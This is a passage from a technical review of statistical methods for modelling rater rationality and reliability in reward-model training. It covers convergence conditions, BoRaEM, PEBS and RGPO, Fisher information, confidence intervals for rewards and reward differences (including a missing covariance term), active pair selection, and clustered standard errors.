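where μ is the probability of the choice at the true weights, and require M to be less than min(λ_φ, λ_ψ)/(6c₀) for a constant c₀ from the proof. The algorithm moves one set of weights at a time, so strong coupling could make each step undo the progress of the last.

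A developer can estimate M and both eigenvalues by averaging over the data and replacing the true weights with the fitted ones. But this check is circular, since it relies on a fit that may be wrong, and the distance from the starting point to the truth is unknown outside a simulation. The coupling condition may also be very hard to meet in practice. PRISM's reward model has 2,048 features, and if some are nearly redundant, λ_φ is close to zero and the condition allows almost no coupling. A more practical check is to run the algorithm from many starting points and compare the likelihoods and rankings it reaches. If these differ, the starting point matters, though agreement would not prove that the answer is right.

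Liu and colleagues got encouraging results in simulations that drew every starting weight at random between −1 and 1. Over 100 trials, the average error fell as n and T grew. The simulated raters had β = x + x³/2 + x²/3, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. This β always has the same sign as x, so half the raters tended to pick the worse response (own calculation). The algorithm could still recover the rewards because the simulation's fixed part, ψ₀(x) = x, was correct. However, the simulated problem was far smaller than PRISM's, with three reward weights and two rationality weights.

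In the PRISM fit, Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs in batches of 32, for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00005. This comes to about 21,000 updates, with learning rates that add up to 1.06. With plain gradient steps, the error in a direction where the loss has a curvature of 0.1 would still be about 90% of its initial value (own calculation). They chose the number of passes by performance on the other 20%, which is a sensible way to get good predictions. But a fit can predict well without having reached the minimum of the loss, and this theory's confidence intervals assume that the optimisation error is negligible.

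### How much each comparison contributes

Statisticians measure what a comparison reveals about the weights by its Fisher information. More information means smaller standard errors. If β is known, one comparison contributes

β² · μ(βΔ)(1 − μ(βΔ)) · zzᵀ

to the information about θ. The factor is β² because a small change in θ moves the argument of μ by β times as much, and information grows with the square of that effect. The table gives the factor in front of zzᵀ (own calculation).

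| Rationality | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

For close pairs, 100 comparisons by raters with β = 0.1 contribute as much information as one by a rater with β = 1. Near-random raters therefore add almost nothing once the model identifies them as such, but in a pooled fit they distort the reward differences. If the fit has the sign of β right, a rater with β = −1 contributes as much as one with β = 1, because reliably wrong answers are equally informative.

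The most rational raters are most useful on close calls. When Δ = 3, a rater with β = 2 almost always picks the better response, so the choice provides little information about the size of the difference. Easy pairs are more useful for estimating rationality. A comparison's information about γ contains the factor (θ·z)², which is zero when both responses are equally good. It would therefore be hard to tell careful raters from careless ones using a dataset of only close calls.

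### BoRaEM: a separate β for every rater

BoRaEM estimates one β per rater and one reward per item, without using profiles or feature vectors, so it suits a fixed collection of items that many people compare. Its name combines "Boltzmann-rational", a common label for the model μ(βΔ), with expectation maximisation (EM). EM alternates between averaging over unobserved quantities and updating the parameters.

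The difficulty it addresses is that the logarithm of the logistic curve μ has no simple maximum to solve for. Let d be the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and let v = βd. Shejole and colleagues use the identity

μ(v) = ½ exp(v/2) · E[exp(−ωv²/2)],

where ω is a random number from the Pólya-Gamma distribution. For any given ω, the log-likelihood of the comparison is v/2 − ωv²/2 plus a constant, which is a simple quadratic in v. Since ω is unobserved, BoRaEM replaces it with its expected value under the current estimates, κ = tanh(v/2)/(2v), or ¼ when v = 0.

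With each κ held fixed, the best β for a rater has a closed form:

β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where the sums run over that rater's comparisons. The rewards then solve a system of linear equations in which each comparison has weight β²κ, so near-random raters again count for very little. BoRaEM alternates between these updates, recomputes κ and repeats until the likelihood stops improving. The paper lists the update of β first, but all rewards start at zero, which would set every β to zero and leave the algorithm stuck. The first update has to be that of the rewards (own derivation).

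In practice, BoRaEM also pulls each β towards zero by adding 1 to Σκd². Suppose a rater with a current β of 0.8 has made four comparisons, with reward differences of 2, 1, 1 and −1, where the minus sign marks a choice of the worse item. The new β is 0.59 with the pull and would be 0.97 without it (own calculation). The pull weakens as a rater makes more comparisons, so a rater with few comparisons needs more evidence from each one to gain influence.

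Shejole and colleagues relate the updates to the known problem of recovering a rank-one matrix. The products of rationality and reward form a matrix with one row per rater and one column per item. Every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards, so the matrix has rank one. Each comparison gives partial information about the difference between two entries in one row. Using existing results on such matrices, they show that every local minimum of the problem solved in each EM round is near that round's best solution, up to an error that depends on how far a certain target matrix is from rank one.

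The theorem's conditions are much stricter than real data allow. It limits rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a rater with β = 1 would prefer the best item to the worst only 55% of the time. But BoRaEM's normalisation gives the rewards a root-mean-square size of 1. The number of comparisons must also grow in proportion to the number of raters times the number of items. In the larger of the two real datasets, this product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons (own calculation). The theorem also applies only to single rounds. For the whole procedure, the paper establishes only that the likelihood never falls and that the estimates converge to a stationary point, which need not be the best fit.

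The two real datasets have known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons among 9,150 photographs of faces, judging which person was older. In Passage, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons among 472 texts, judging which was harder to read. The table shows how often the scores fitted by BoRaEM, the Bradley–Terry model, Crowd-BT and HBTL put two items in the correct order. HBTL, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, fits the same model as BoRaEM by alternating gradient descent.

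| Method | FaceAge | Passage | Time on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

Modelling reliability gains only 0.2 percentage points on FaceAge, perhaps because its creators had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age gaps. It gains between 1.5 and 2 points on Passage, where Crowd-BT does best. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over the other methods that model reliability is its speed.

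Shejole and colleagues then added artificial raters to both datasets. The number added ranged from 10% to 80% of the number of original raters, or up to 44.4% of the new total. These raters answered at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or reversed the right answer, and one test mixed all three types equally. On average, each made as many comparisons as a real rater. On FaceAge, BoRaEM and HBTL stayed among the best methods throughout, followed by Crowd-BT, while the accuracy of the plain Bradley–Terry model dropped substantially.

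As a rough illustration, suppose genuine raters have β = 1 and the true difference is 1. If 44.4% of raters choose at random, a pooled fit estimates the difference as 0.53. If that 44.4% are instead adversaries with β = −1, the estimate is 0.10 (own calculation). The estimated order is still right on average, but the signal is so weak that chance can easily reverse the order.

Estimating a separate β for each rater can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce. In simulations with 100 items, 500 raters and every β between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model was more accurate than BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT when there were only a few thousand comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, each rater has made only four, which is too few to estimate their reliability well. Pooling the raters also distorts the results only mildly when none of them are adversarial.

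### PEBS: adjusting to how raters use a scale

Numerical scores reveal something that choices do not, which is how each rater uses the scale. One person may score most responses between 40 and 60 and another between 10 and 95, though both rank them alike. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this with a straight line for each rater:

score = slope × reward + offset + noise.

The slope resembles β, but β also reflects the noise in a rater's impressions. A rater who keeps every score within a narrow range has a small slope but can still be perfectly consistent and have a high β.

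PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It first fits a line to each rater's scores by least squares, then pulls the slope towards the group average:

final slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × group slope, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the estimated variance of true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's slope. If V equals τ², the final slope lies halfway between the two slopes. As a rater supplies more scores, V falls and ω approaches 1. PEBS treats the offset the same way. It works only on the reward model's output, so the model itself does not change.

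Raj fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, as a reward model on 26,876 PRISM pairs, then predicted held-out scores from 1,394 participants. With one line for all participants, the typical error (root mean square) was 25.52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Using a separate line for each participant reduced the error to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the error with the common line. The reduction was 7.55% when Raj trained on earlier scores and predicted later ones, and 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

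Most of the PRISM gain came from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adding the slopes reduced it by about one more percentage point. An offset cancels when the same rater compares two responses, so most of what PEBS corrects does not affect comparisons. The slope does affect how strong a preference the model predicts. On held-out pairs, PEBS improved the average log-likelihood by 5.7%, but the typical pair hardly changed, and a minority of raters accounted for the gain.

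PEBS cannot improve best-of-N selection directly, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order of scores and the highest-scoring response stays the same. In Raj's data, accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without shrinkage. Raj also relabelled the pairs with the corrected rewards, trained language models on them with DPO, and reported accuracy gains of 8.8 points on Llama-3-8B and 12.9 on Mistral-7B. But the uncorrected reward model would order two responses from the same rater the same way, so the gains may come from replacing human labels with the reward model's labels (own inference).

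Shrinkage increased the error for 28.1% of raters. This is a particular risk for people who have given few ratings and whose views lie far from the average. PEBS was worse than a single line shared by all raters at around three scores per rater, but better from five onwards. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 scores per rater to match the shared line.

Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the differences between raters. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This suggests that people who share a profile can respond very differently, but it does not refute Liu and colleagues' profile-based β, because slope and offset are not the same as rationality.

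### Weighting pairs by agreement

When several people judge the same pair, their agreement provides evidence about reliability before any reward model exists. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use this evidence in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method described in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each pair has a hidden true label of "first better", "second better" or "tie". Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of nine probabilities that gives the chance of each answer for each true label.

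RGPO estimates these tables with an EM algorithm that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. The algorithm starts with provisional estimates and uses them to compute the probability of each true label for every pair. It then recalculates how often each rater gives each answer, weighting each pair by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. A rater's reliability is the average chance of answering correctly across the three labels, which is one third for someone who guesses at random. RGPO then drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie.

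For the remaining pairs, it measures how strongly the raters agree, giving more reliable raters more say and ignoring tie votes. Let H be the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote splits evenly. With s = 1 − H, the pair's weight in training is

½(tanh(s/λ) + 1).

This weighting is mild, since even an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5. If λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a pair split three to two among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51 (own calculation).

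Weighting the loss also differs from including β in the model. If five raters with β = 1 split three to two, the estimated reward difference is 0.41. RGPO trains only on the winning label, and a lower weight only makes the updates smaller. Without another constraint, training would keep widening the gap between the two responses at any positive weight (own derivation). A confusion matrix also doesn't include the size of the reward difference. Huang and colleagues argue that joint estimation avoids penalising raters who receive ambiguous pairs. The tie label helps with this, but a rater who happens to judge many close pairs may still look less reliable than one who judges easy pairs.

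Huang and colleagues trained language models on two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 identified raters. Their HelpSteer2 collection has 11,824 pairs but no rater identities, so they treated each position in the list of labels as one rater. They compared the trained models with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers win, corrected for length.

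For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, RGPO raised the win rate from 35.55% to 38.30%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate rose from 50.82% to 51.95%, but it fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Without RGPO, SimPO training on HelpSteer2 lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 31.61% to 12.31%. With RGPO, the win rate fell only to 25.60%.

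Most of the improvement on Llama-3-8B with DPO seems to come from better labels. Without the agreement weights, the win rate was still 37.48%. With the weights but without the estimated labels, it was 35.77%, barely above plain DPO. Ties make up 29% of MultiPref pairs under the estimated labels, compared with 12% under equal voting, so RGPO trains on fewer disputed pairs. Simply removing the pairs for which raters reported the least confidence gave 36.08%.

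RGPO has no equivalent of the shrinkage in BoRaEM and PEBS. Huang and colleagues found that most of the MultiPref raters with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few pairs, so their scores reflected a lack of data more than poor judgement.

### What each method needs

The four methods need different records about the raters.

| Method | Needed besides the judgements | What it estimates | Rater with little history |
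|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Rater profiles and response features | One β per profile | β comes from the profile |
| BoRaEM | Rater identities and items shared between raters | One β per rater | β stays near 0 |
| PEBS | Rater identities and at least five numerical scores each | One slope and offset per rater | Slope and offset stay near the group's |
| RGPO | Rater identities and several labels on each pair | One confusion matrix per rater | Estimates are unstable |

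PRISM records identities, profiles and scores, but each response has only one rater, so RGPO cannot measure agreement and BoRaEM has no items that raters share. One participant's choices could reflect large reward differences and a low β, or small differences and a high β, and no one else's choices would show which (own derivation). Liu and colleagues can compare participants only because their reward model applies the same weights θ to every response, so one person's choices affect the scores of responses that others judged.

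A linear reward of this kind would also allow a separate β for each PRISM participant, estimated from that person's own pairs and pulled towards the value predicted from their profile. The estimate would depend mostly on the profile for people with few pairs, and mostly on their own choices for people with many. None of the four papers tests this combination.

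## Confidence intervals for one reward and for a difference between two

The fitted weights θ̂ depend on which raters judged which responses, so another sample of comparisons would give different weights and rewards. Liu and colleagues derive how much these would vary and use the result to put a confidence interval around the reward of any response. They also build an interval for the difference between the rewards of two responses, but it omits a covariance term that can change its width by a large factor.

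### How far the fitted weights may be from the truth

During fitting, each comparison pushes the weights in proportion to y − μ, the gap between the rater's choice y and its predicted probability μ. At the true weights, this gap has mean zero and variance μ(1 − μ). By the central limit theorem, the average push over n comparisons is therefore approximately normal with mean zero when n is large.

Maximum likelihood stops where the average push in the recorded data is zero. To get there from the true weights, the estimate has to move just far enough to cancel the random push. The Fisher information I measures how fast the average push changes as the weights move, so

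estimate − truth ≈ I⁻¹ × average push.

The average push has covariance I/n, so the estimate has covariance I⁻¹(I/n)I⁻¹ = I⁻¹/n.

When the reward weights θ and the rationality weights γ are both unknown, the information matrix has a block for each set and a block that links them:

I_θθ = E[μ(1 − μ) β² zzᵀ]

I_γγ = E[μ(1 − μ) (θ·z)² ψψᵀ]

I_θγ = E[μ(1 − μ) β (θ·z) zψᵀ]

E is the average over comparisons, z is the difference between the two feature vectors, and ψ is the list of profile features. The size of the third block is the coupling M from the convergence theorem.

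Liu and colleagues prove that their alternating algorithm's output has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate, provided that the number of rounds T grows fast enough for nρ₁ᵀ to approach zero, where n is the number of training pairs and ρ₁ is a constant between 0 and 1. With about 33,800 pairs and ρ₁ = 0.99, nρ₁ᵀ is 1.5 after 1,000 rounds and 0.00006 after 2,000 (own calculation).

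### The cost of estimating rationality

If the rationality weights were known, the covariance of θ̂ would be I_θθ⁻¹/n. Because they are not, it is

Σ = (1/n) (I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_θγᵀ)⁻¹.

The subtracted term is the information about θ that the data cannot separate from information about γ. If a small change in the reward weights would have exactly the same effect on the choice probabilities as some change in the rationality weights, the choices give no evidence for one change over the other, so the interval has to allow for both.

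In the earlier example with one feature, 73 of 100 raters with β = 1 preferred the first response, which gave a weight of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.23. Suppose we add 100 raters from a second group, 73 of whom also prefer the first response. If we knew that their β was also 1, the standard error would fall to 0.16. If their β is unknown, we can estimate only the product of their β and the weight, which is 0.99. Averaged over all 200 comparisons, the information on θ is 0.197 per comparison before the correction and half that after it, because the second group's choices only help estimate its own β. The standard error therefore stays at 0.23 (own calculation).

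With more than one feature, the second group does help, because its choices show how much one feature matters relative to another, though not the overall scale of the rewards. When profiles are independent of prompts and reward differences are small, the correction increases the variance of an estimated reward difference by an amount proportional to the square of that difference (own derivation). It therefore has little effect when two responses have nearly equal rewards, and matters more for a statement such as "this response is 3 units better".

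The standard error also depends on how the model fixes the unit of reward. In the example, the first group sets the unit, because its β is 1 by definition. If we instead code the groups as +1 and −1, so that the average of the two groups has β = 1, the linking block is zero and the standard error is 0.16 (own calculation). The choices are the same, but the average rater now sets the unit, and there are 200 choices with information about that rater, compared with 100 for the first group.

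Liu and colleagues write that the correction inflates the variance compared with a model that treats all raters alike. This holds if all else is equal, but I_θθ also depends on β², so a dataset with many highly rational raters can give narrower intervals than that model even after the correction.

### Intervals for the rationality weights

Swapping the roles of θ and γ in the formula gives standard errors for the rationality weights. On PRISM, Liu and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.188 for raters aged 35 to 44 and 0.283 for those aged 55 to 64, relative to the reference age group. The coefficient is −0.079 for raters who were unsure whether they had used a language model directly and 0.203 for those somewhat familiar with such models. The coefficient for fluent English is only 0.009, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014. None of the published intervals includes zero, and Liu and colleagues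 conclude that rationality varies substantially with background.

These intervals look too narrow. The one for men runs from 0.050 to 0.057, which implies a standard error of about 0.0018. A comparison's information about this coefficient is at most a quarter of the squared reward difference, because μ(1 − μ) never exceeds ¼. Even if all 42,306 pairs contributed, the typical reward difference would have to be about 5 for the standard error to be that small. The paper's two printed examples have differences of 0.02 and 1.55. If 1.5 were typical, the half-width would be at least 0.013, and an interval that wide around the coefficient for fluent English would include zero (own calculation). Either rewards on PRISM are far more spread out than in those examples, or the intervals understate the uncertainty.

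### The interval for one reward

The 95% confidence interval for the reward of a response with feature vector φ is

θ̂·φ ± 1.96 · √(φᵀΣφ).

The centre θ̂·φ is the estimated reward, and the square root is its standard error. A 99% interval would use 2.58 instead of 1.96.

The variance of a response's estimated reward is φᵀΣφ, where φ is the response's feature vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. Suppose there are two features with estimated weights θ̂ = (0.1, 0.5). Their standard errors are 0.5 and 0.1, and their errors are uncorrelated, so Σ = diag(0.25, 0.01). For a response with φ = (1, 0.2), the variance is 1² × 0.25 + 0.2² × 0.01 = 0.2504. The 95% interval is 0.20 ± 0.98, and almost all of its width comes from uncertainty about the first feature's weight.

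If the errors in the two weights are correlated, the variance also includes twice the product of the two features and the covariance of the errors. When an overestimate of one weight usually comes with an underestimate of the other, the errors partly cancel for a response that has both features, so its interval is narrower than it would be with uncorrelated errors.

A response thus gets a wide interval when it has large values for features whose weights are estimated imprecisely. Raters may have compared few pairs that differed in those features, or most of the comparisons may have come from raters with β near zero.

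### Coverage in simulations

Liu and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated choices from their own model. Each prompt was a random number s, and each response was a random number a. The three features were s²a, a²s and as, with true reward weights of ¼, ½ and ⅓. The intervals for individual parameters had an average coverage of 95.8% with 200 comparisons, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600. The table gives the results for the rewards of four responses, along with the true rewards, which were calculated for this report.

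| Prompt and response | True reward | Coverage, n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 600 | Length, n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = ½, a = ¼ | 0.07 | 94.3% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 0.419 | 0.275 | 0.224 |
| s = ½, a = ½ | 0.18 | 91.7% | 92.2% | 95.3% | 0.770 | 0.511 | 0.417 |
| s = 1, a = ¼ | 0.18 | 93.2% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 0.904 | 0.596 | 0.488 |
| s = 1, a = ½ | 0.42 | 91.7% | 92.3% | 95.3% | 1.688 | 1.125 | 0.921 |

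With 600 comparisons, coverage is close to the nominal 95%. With 400 it is about 92%, so the intervals miss the true reward in about 8% of samples. If these figures come from 2,000 trials, as those for the parameters do, chance would explain a deviation of only about one percentage point (own calculation).

In theory, the length of a confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 400 to 600 comparisons should divide it by 1.22, and it does almost exactly for all four responses. Going from 200 to 400 should divide it by 1.41, but the actual factor is about 1.5, which suggests the large-sample approximation is still rough at 200.

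The intervals are also long compared with the rewards. Even with 600 comparisons and only five unknown weights, half the average length is greater than the true reward in every row. A typical interval would therefore include zero, although all four true rewards are positive.

### Why a single reward has no natural zero

An interval for one reward needs a zero point, and comparisons do not provide one. The zero could even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues therefore advise imposing a normalisation or interpreting a reward model only through its comparisons and rankings.

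Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025) face a related difficulty when ranking language models in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*. Comparing two models gives partial information about their relative ranks, but little about where either ranks among all the candidates.

A linear reward model avoids the problem by assumption. Its weights are estimated from differences between feature vectors, then multiplied by the whole feature vector of a single response. The result is the estimated difference in reward between this response and an imaginary one whose features are all zero. No rater has seen such a response, and with the 2,048 features of a language model, it may not correspond to any text.

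Choosing a different zero for the features changes the interval for a single reward. In the two-feature example, the response with φ = (1, 0.2) had a reward of 0.20 ± 0.98. If we subtract 1 from the first feature of every response, the differences z stay the same, and so do θ̂, Σ and the fit to the data. But this response now has φ = (0, 0.2), and its reward becomes 0.10 ± 0.04. If we also subtract 0.2 from every response's second feature, its reward becomes exactly 0 with an interval of zero width (own calculation). Making any other response the reference point would give that response a zero-width interval too.

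The simulations could not reveal this problem because their true rewards came from the same linear formula with the same zero, so each interval had a well-defined true value to cover. With human raters, a wide interval around one reward may mean that the data contain little information about the response, or only that its features are far from zero. The choice of zero also affects any rule that ranks candidates by their lower confidence bounds, since each bound is for a single reward rather than a difference.

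### The difference between two responses

The zero point cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. If their feature vectors are φ₀ and φ₁, the estimated difference is θ̂·(φ₀ − φ₁), and its variance is

(φ₀ − φ₁)ᵀ Σ (φ₀ − φ₁) = φ₀ᵀΣφ₀ + φ₁ᵀΣφ₁ − 2φ₀ᵀΣφ₁.

Liu and colleagues use only the first two terms on the right. They argue that the responses can be treated as independent given the prompt, because they come from two different language models. But the interval describes the error in θ̂, which comes from the sample of human comparisons. Both rewards use the same θ̂, so their errors are correlated however the responses were generated. Similarly, a scale that reads half a kilogram too high gives the wrong weight for each of two parcels but the right difference between them.

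Suppose the second response in the example has φ₁ = (1, −0.2). Its estimated reward is 0, compared with 0.20 for the first. Adding the separate variances gives 0.2504 + 0.2504 = 0.5008, and an interval of 0.20 ± 1.39 for the difference. But the responses differ only in the feature whose weight is well known, so the uncertain weight cancels and the correct variance is 0.4² × 0.01 = 0.0016. This gives an interval of 0.20 ± 0.08. The wider interval includes zero, so we would call the responses tied, while the correct one lies entirely above zero and shows that the first response has the higher reward.

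If the two rewards have equal variances and their errors have correlation c, the correct half-width for their difference is √(1 − c) times the half-width obtained by summing the variances. This factor is 32% when c is 0.9 and 10% when c is 0.99. In the example, c is 0.997.

The summed interval can also be too narrow. With φ₁ = (−1, 0.2), the responses differ by 2 in the uncertain feature, so the correct half-width is 1.96, but the summed one is still 1.39 (own calculation). Responses to the same prompt usually share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so positive correlation seems far more likely for language models. The summed intervals are therefore probably too wide in most cases.

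For responses that are not independent, Liu and colleagues bound the variance above by the square of the sum of the two standard errors. This bound is safe, but in the original example it gives a half-width of 1.96, which is 25 times the correct one. The bound is unnecessary because the missing covariance term can be computed from the same Σ and feature vectors as the other two terms.

The published simulations do not test the interval for a difference, so they could not have revealed the mistake. The submission history of the paper by Liu and colleagues lists only one version, dated 2 December 2025. The speaker page *Pangpang Liu* in the programme of the 2026 Joint Statistical Meetings lists a talk with the same title on 2 August but contains no formulas, so it does not show whether the talk corrected the interval.

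### Comparing zephyr-7b-beta with dolly-v2-7b

Liu and colleagues apply the summed interval to two open language models. Zephyr-7b-beta is a version of Mistral 7B trained on preferences with DPO, and dolly-v2-7b is an instruction-following model from Databricks. Each model answered 805 test instructions from AlpacaFarm. The reward model fitted to PRISM scored the answers, and each tie counted as half a win. Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%.

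The paper does not give the number of ties, but the win rate implies that zephyr won exactly 6 more comparisons than it lost (own calculation). It could have won 6, lost none and tied 799, or won 206, lost 200 and tied 399. The first result would mean that almost every comparison was undecided, and the second that each model did better on different prompts.

The two examples in the paper suggest that ties were common. One is the pair of film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472. Zephyr reviewed *Tenet*, and Dolly reviewed *Alita: Battle Angel*. Dolly's review mistakenly praised Will Smith for playing James Cameron, whom it had just named as the film's producer. The interval for the difference in scores, −1.138 to 1.183, includes zero, so the pair is a tie. A person who cared about accuracy might well disagree, but the interval covers only the error in estimating the reward weights, not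 whether the features capture a mistake like this one.

The other example is a request for a Bloody Mary recipe. Zephyr gave a full recipe for a tequila variation and scored 1.445. Dolly listed some ingredients, then switched to messages from someone called Alex about a custom order, and scored −0.101. The interval for the difference runs from 0.384 to 2.708, which counts as a win for zephyr.

Both intervals have a half-width of about 1.16, although the texts have almost nothing in common. This is probably because most of the variance comes from something that nearly all responses share, such as a feature with a large and almost constant value (own inference). That part of the variance would cancel in a correct interval for the difference.

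With a half-width of 1.16, zephyr's response has to score 1.16 higher to count as a win. A rater with β = 1 would prefer a response with that advantage 76% of the time, so many pairs count as ties even though three out of four such raters would agree on them. If the errors in the two rewards had a correlation of 0.9, the half-width would fall to 0.37, and at 0.99 it would fall to 0.12 (own calculation). The film reviews would still be tied and the cocktail recipe would still be a win. But pairs with differences between the new half-width and 1.16 would become wins or losses, and the published figures don't show which model would gain.

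Liu and colleagues say they meant the experiment to illustrate the method rather than to establish which model is better. Counting 805 separate verdicts would be a poor way to establish that, even with the right variance. If the models were equally good on every prompt, correct 95% intervals would still produce about 40 false wins and losses. All the verdicts also depend on the same θ̂, so an error in one weight can shift many of them in the same direction. A developer could instead average the feature differences over all prompts and compute a single interval for the average reward difference that also includes the uncertainty from the choice of prompts (own suggestion).

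### Choosing which pairs to label

The same theory can guide data collection, because the information matrix can be used to predict which comparisons would reduce the standard errors most. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) use it in *PILAF* to choose which pairs of responses raters see, assuming that all raters follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Under this assumption, the covariance of the fitted weights is, up to a constant factor, no larger than the inverse of an average of μ(1 − μ)ggᵀ, where g is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards with respect to the weights. For a linear reward, g is z.

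A pair is therefore informative when the two rewards are close, so that the choice is hard to predict, and when g is large. These conditions conflict if there is only one feature, because responses with equal rewards are then identical in that feature. With a weight of 1, the most informative difference is 2.4, where raters choose the better response 92% of the time. With two features, a pair can meet both conditions. If both weights are 1 and one response scores 3 higher on accuracy while the other scores 3 higher on friendliness, the rewards are equal and the choice is highly informative about how raters trade accuracy against friendliness (own calculation).

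PILAF applies this while a language model is being trained. For half of the prompts, it draws both responses from the current model. For the other half, it draws one response from a version moved slightly further in the direction training has already taken the model, and the other from a version moved slightly back towards the starting point. Feng and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this scheme gives the most precise estimates in the directions where errors in the weights would most harm the trained model. On average, generating a pair takes three passes through a model instead of two, but the number of human judgements is the same.

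They tested PILAF by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, collecting new comparisons between rounds. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, replaced human raters and scored the results. PILAF reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through the run, with around 40% less training time. Its final average reward was −9.80, against −10.16 for pairs drawn from the current model alone, and the trained model had drifted less from its starting point. When new comparisons arrived at every training step, the two methods ended with almost the same reward, −4.88 and −4.96, but PILAF again had less drift. The simulated judge was equally reliable on every prompt, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with raters who differ.

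When raters do differ, it also matters who judges a pair, because information grows with β². The survey by Liu and colleagues describes their method for selecting conversations and raters together, which maximises the determinant of the total information matrix and so minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for the weights. Other methods in the survey select the pair whose reward difference has the largest variance for labelling. Calculating that variance requires the covariance term. In the two-feature example, summing the two variances gives 0.50, so the pair would go to a rater even though the responses do not differ in the uncertain feature and the choice could reveal nothing about its weight.

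Choosing pairs based on earlier answers complicates the intervals because the comparisons are no longer independent. Lu and colleagues prove asymptotic normality for one such procedure, in which each language model has its own weights on the features of the prompt. The procedure first mixes the choice that looks best with random exploration, and later uses only the choice that looks best. Their proof combines the dependent observations from both stages, whereas the theorem Liu and colleagues use for their intervals assumes that all comparisons are independent.

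## When the stated coverage cannot be trusted

PRISM's comparisons are not independent either, because the 1,396 participants who held conversations supplied about 30 pairs each on average. The intervals also assume that the features are fixed and few relative to the number of comparisons, that raters choose as the model describes, and that the same reward function applies to new responses. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes valid inference under dependence and misspecification as a largely open problem.

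### One rater, many comparisons

Suppose a rater likes short answers more than the average rater does. This person repeatedly picks the shorter response, which shifts the length weight in the same direction each time. The standard formula treats these choices as independent evidence, although they all come from one person's taste.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each rater as one observation. The first step is to add up all of a rater's pushes at the fitted weights:

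g = Σ (y − μ) β z.

The covariance matrix of the reward weights is then

(nI)⁻¹ (Σ g gᵀ) (nI)⁻¹,

where the sum inside the brackets runs over raters and I is the information per comparison. If the rationality weights are unknown, g also includes the pushes on those weights, and I is the full information matrix. When a rater's pushes are independent, they partly cancel in g, and the result is close to the usual covariance. When they point the same way, g is large and the intervals widen.

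Even a modest correlation can nearly double the standard error. If any two pushes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1 and each rater makes 30 comparisons, the variance is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times the usual figure. Asking the same raters for 60 comparisons each would reduce the variance by only 12%, while recruiting twice as many raters would halve it (own calculation).

Pairs that share responses cause a further problem, even if every rater has the same taste. Four slider scores produce six pairs, but these are not independent, because if a beat b and b beat c, then a must also have beaten c. Suppose the four responses are equally good and the rater's scores put them in a random order. Each response is then equally likely to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 of its pairs, which gives a variance of 1.25. If the three results were independent, as the formula assumes, the variance would be 0.75. The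 true standard errors are therefore 29% larger than the formula gives, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 87% of the time (own calculation). Clustering by rater corrects this too, because all six pairs come from one person.

Kirk and colleagues clustered their standard errors by individual when they tested whether people from different groups raise different topics, but Liu and colleagues treat the PRISM pairs as independent. Liu and colleagues could not simply switch to the clustered formula, because their reward model has 2,048 weights and PRISM has only 1,396 raters with conversations. The formula sums one term per rater, so its variance estimate can cover at most 1,396 independent directions and would be zero in at least 652 directions of the weights (own derivation). Clustering works well only when raters greatly outnumber weights, so a developer would first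 have to compress the features, for example to the 50 combinations that vary most across responses.

Dependence also affects the choice of training length. If Liu and colleagues divided the data by pair, one rater's reactions to the same four responses could appear in both the training and test sets. A model that had just memorised those reactions would do well on the test. Dividing the data by rater avoids this.

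### Many features for the amount of data

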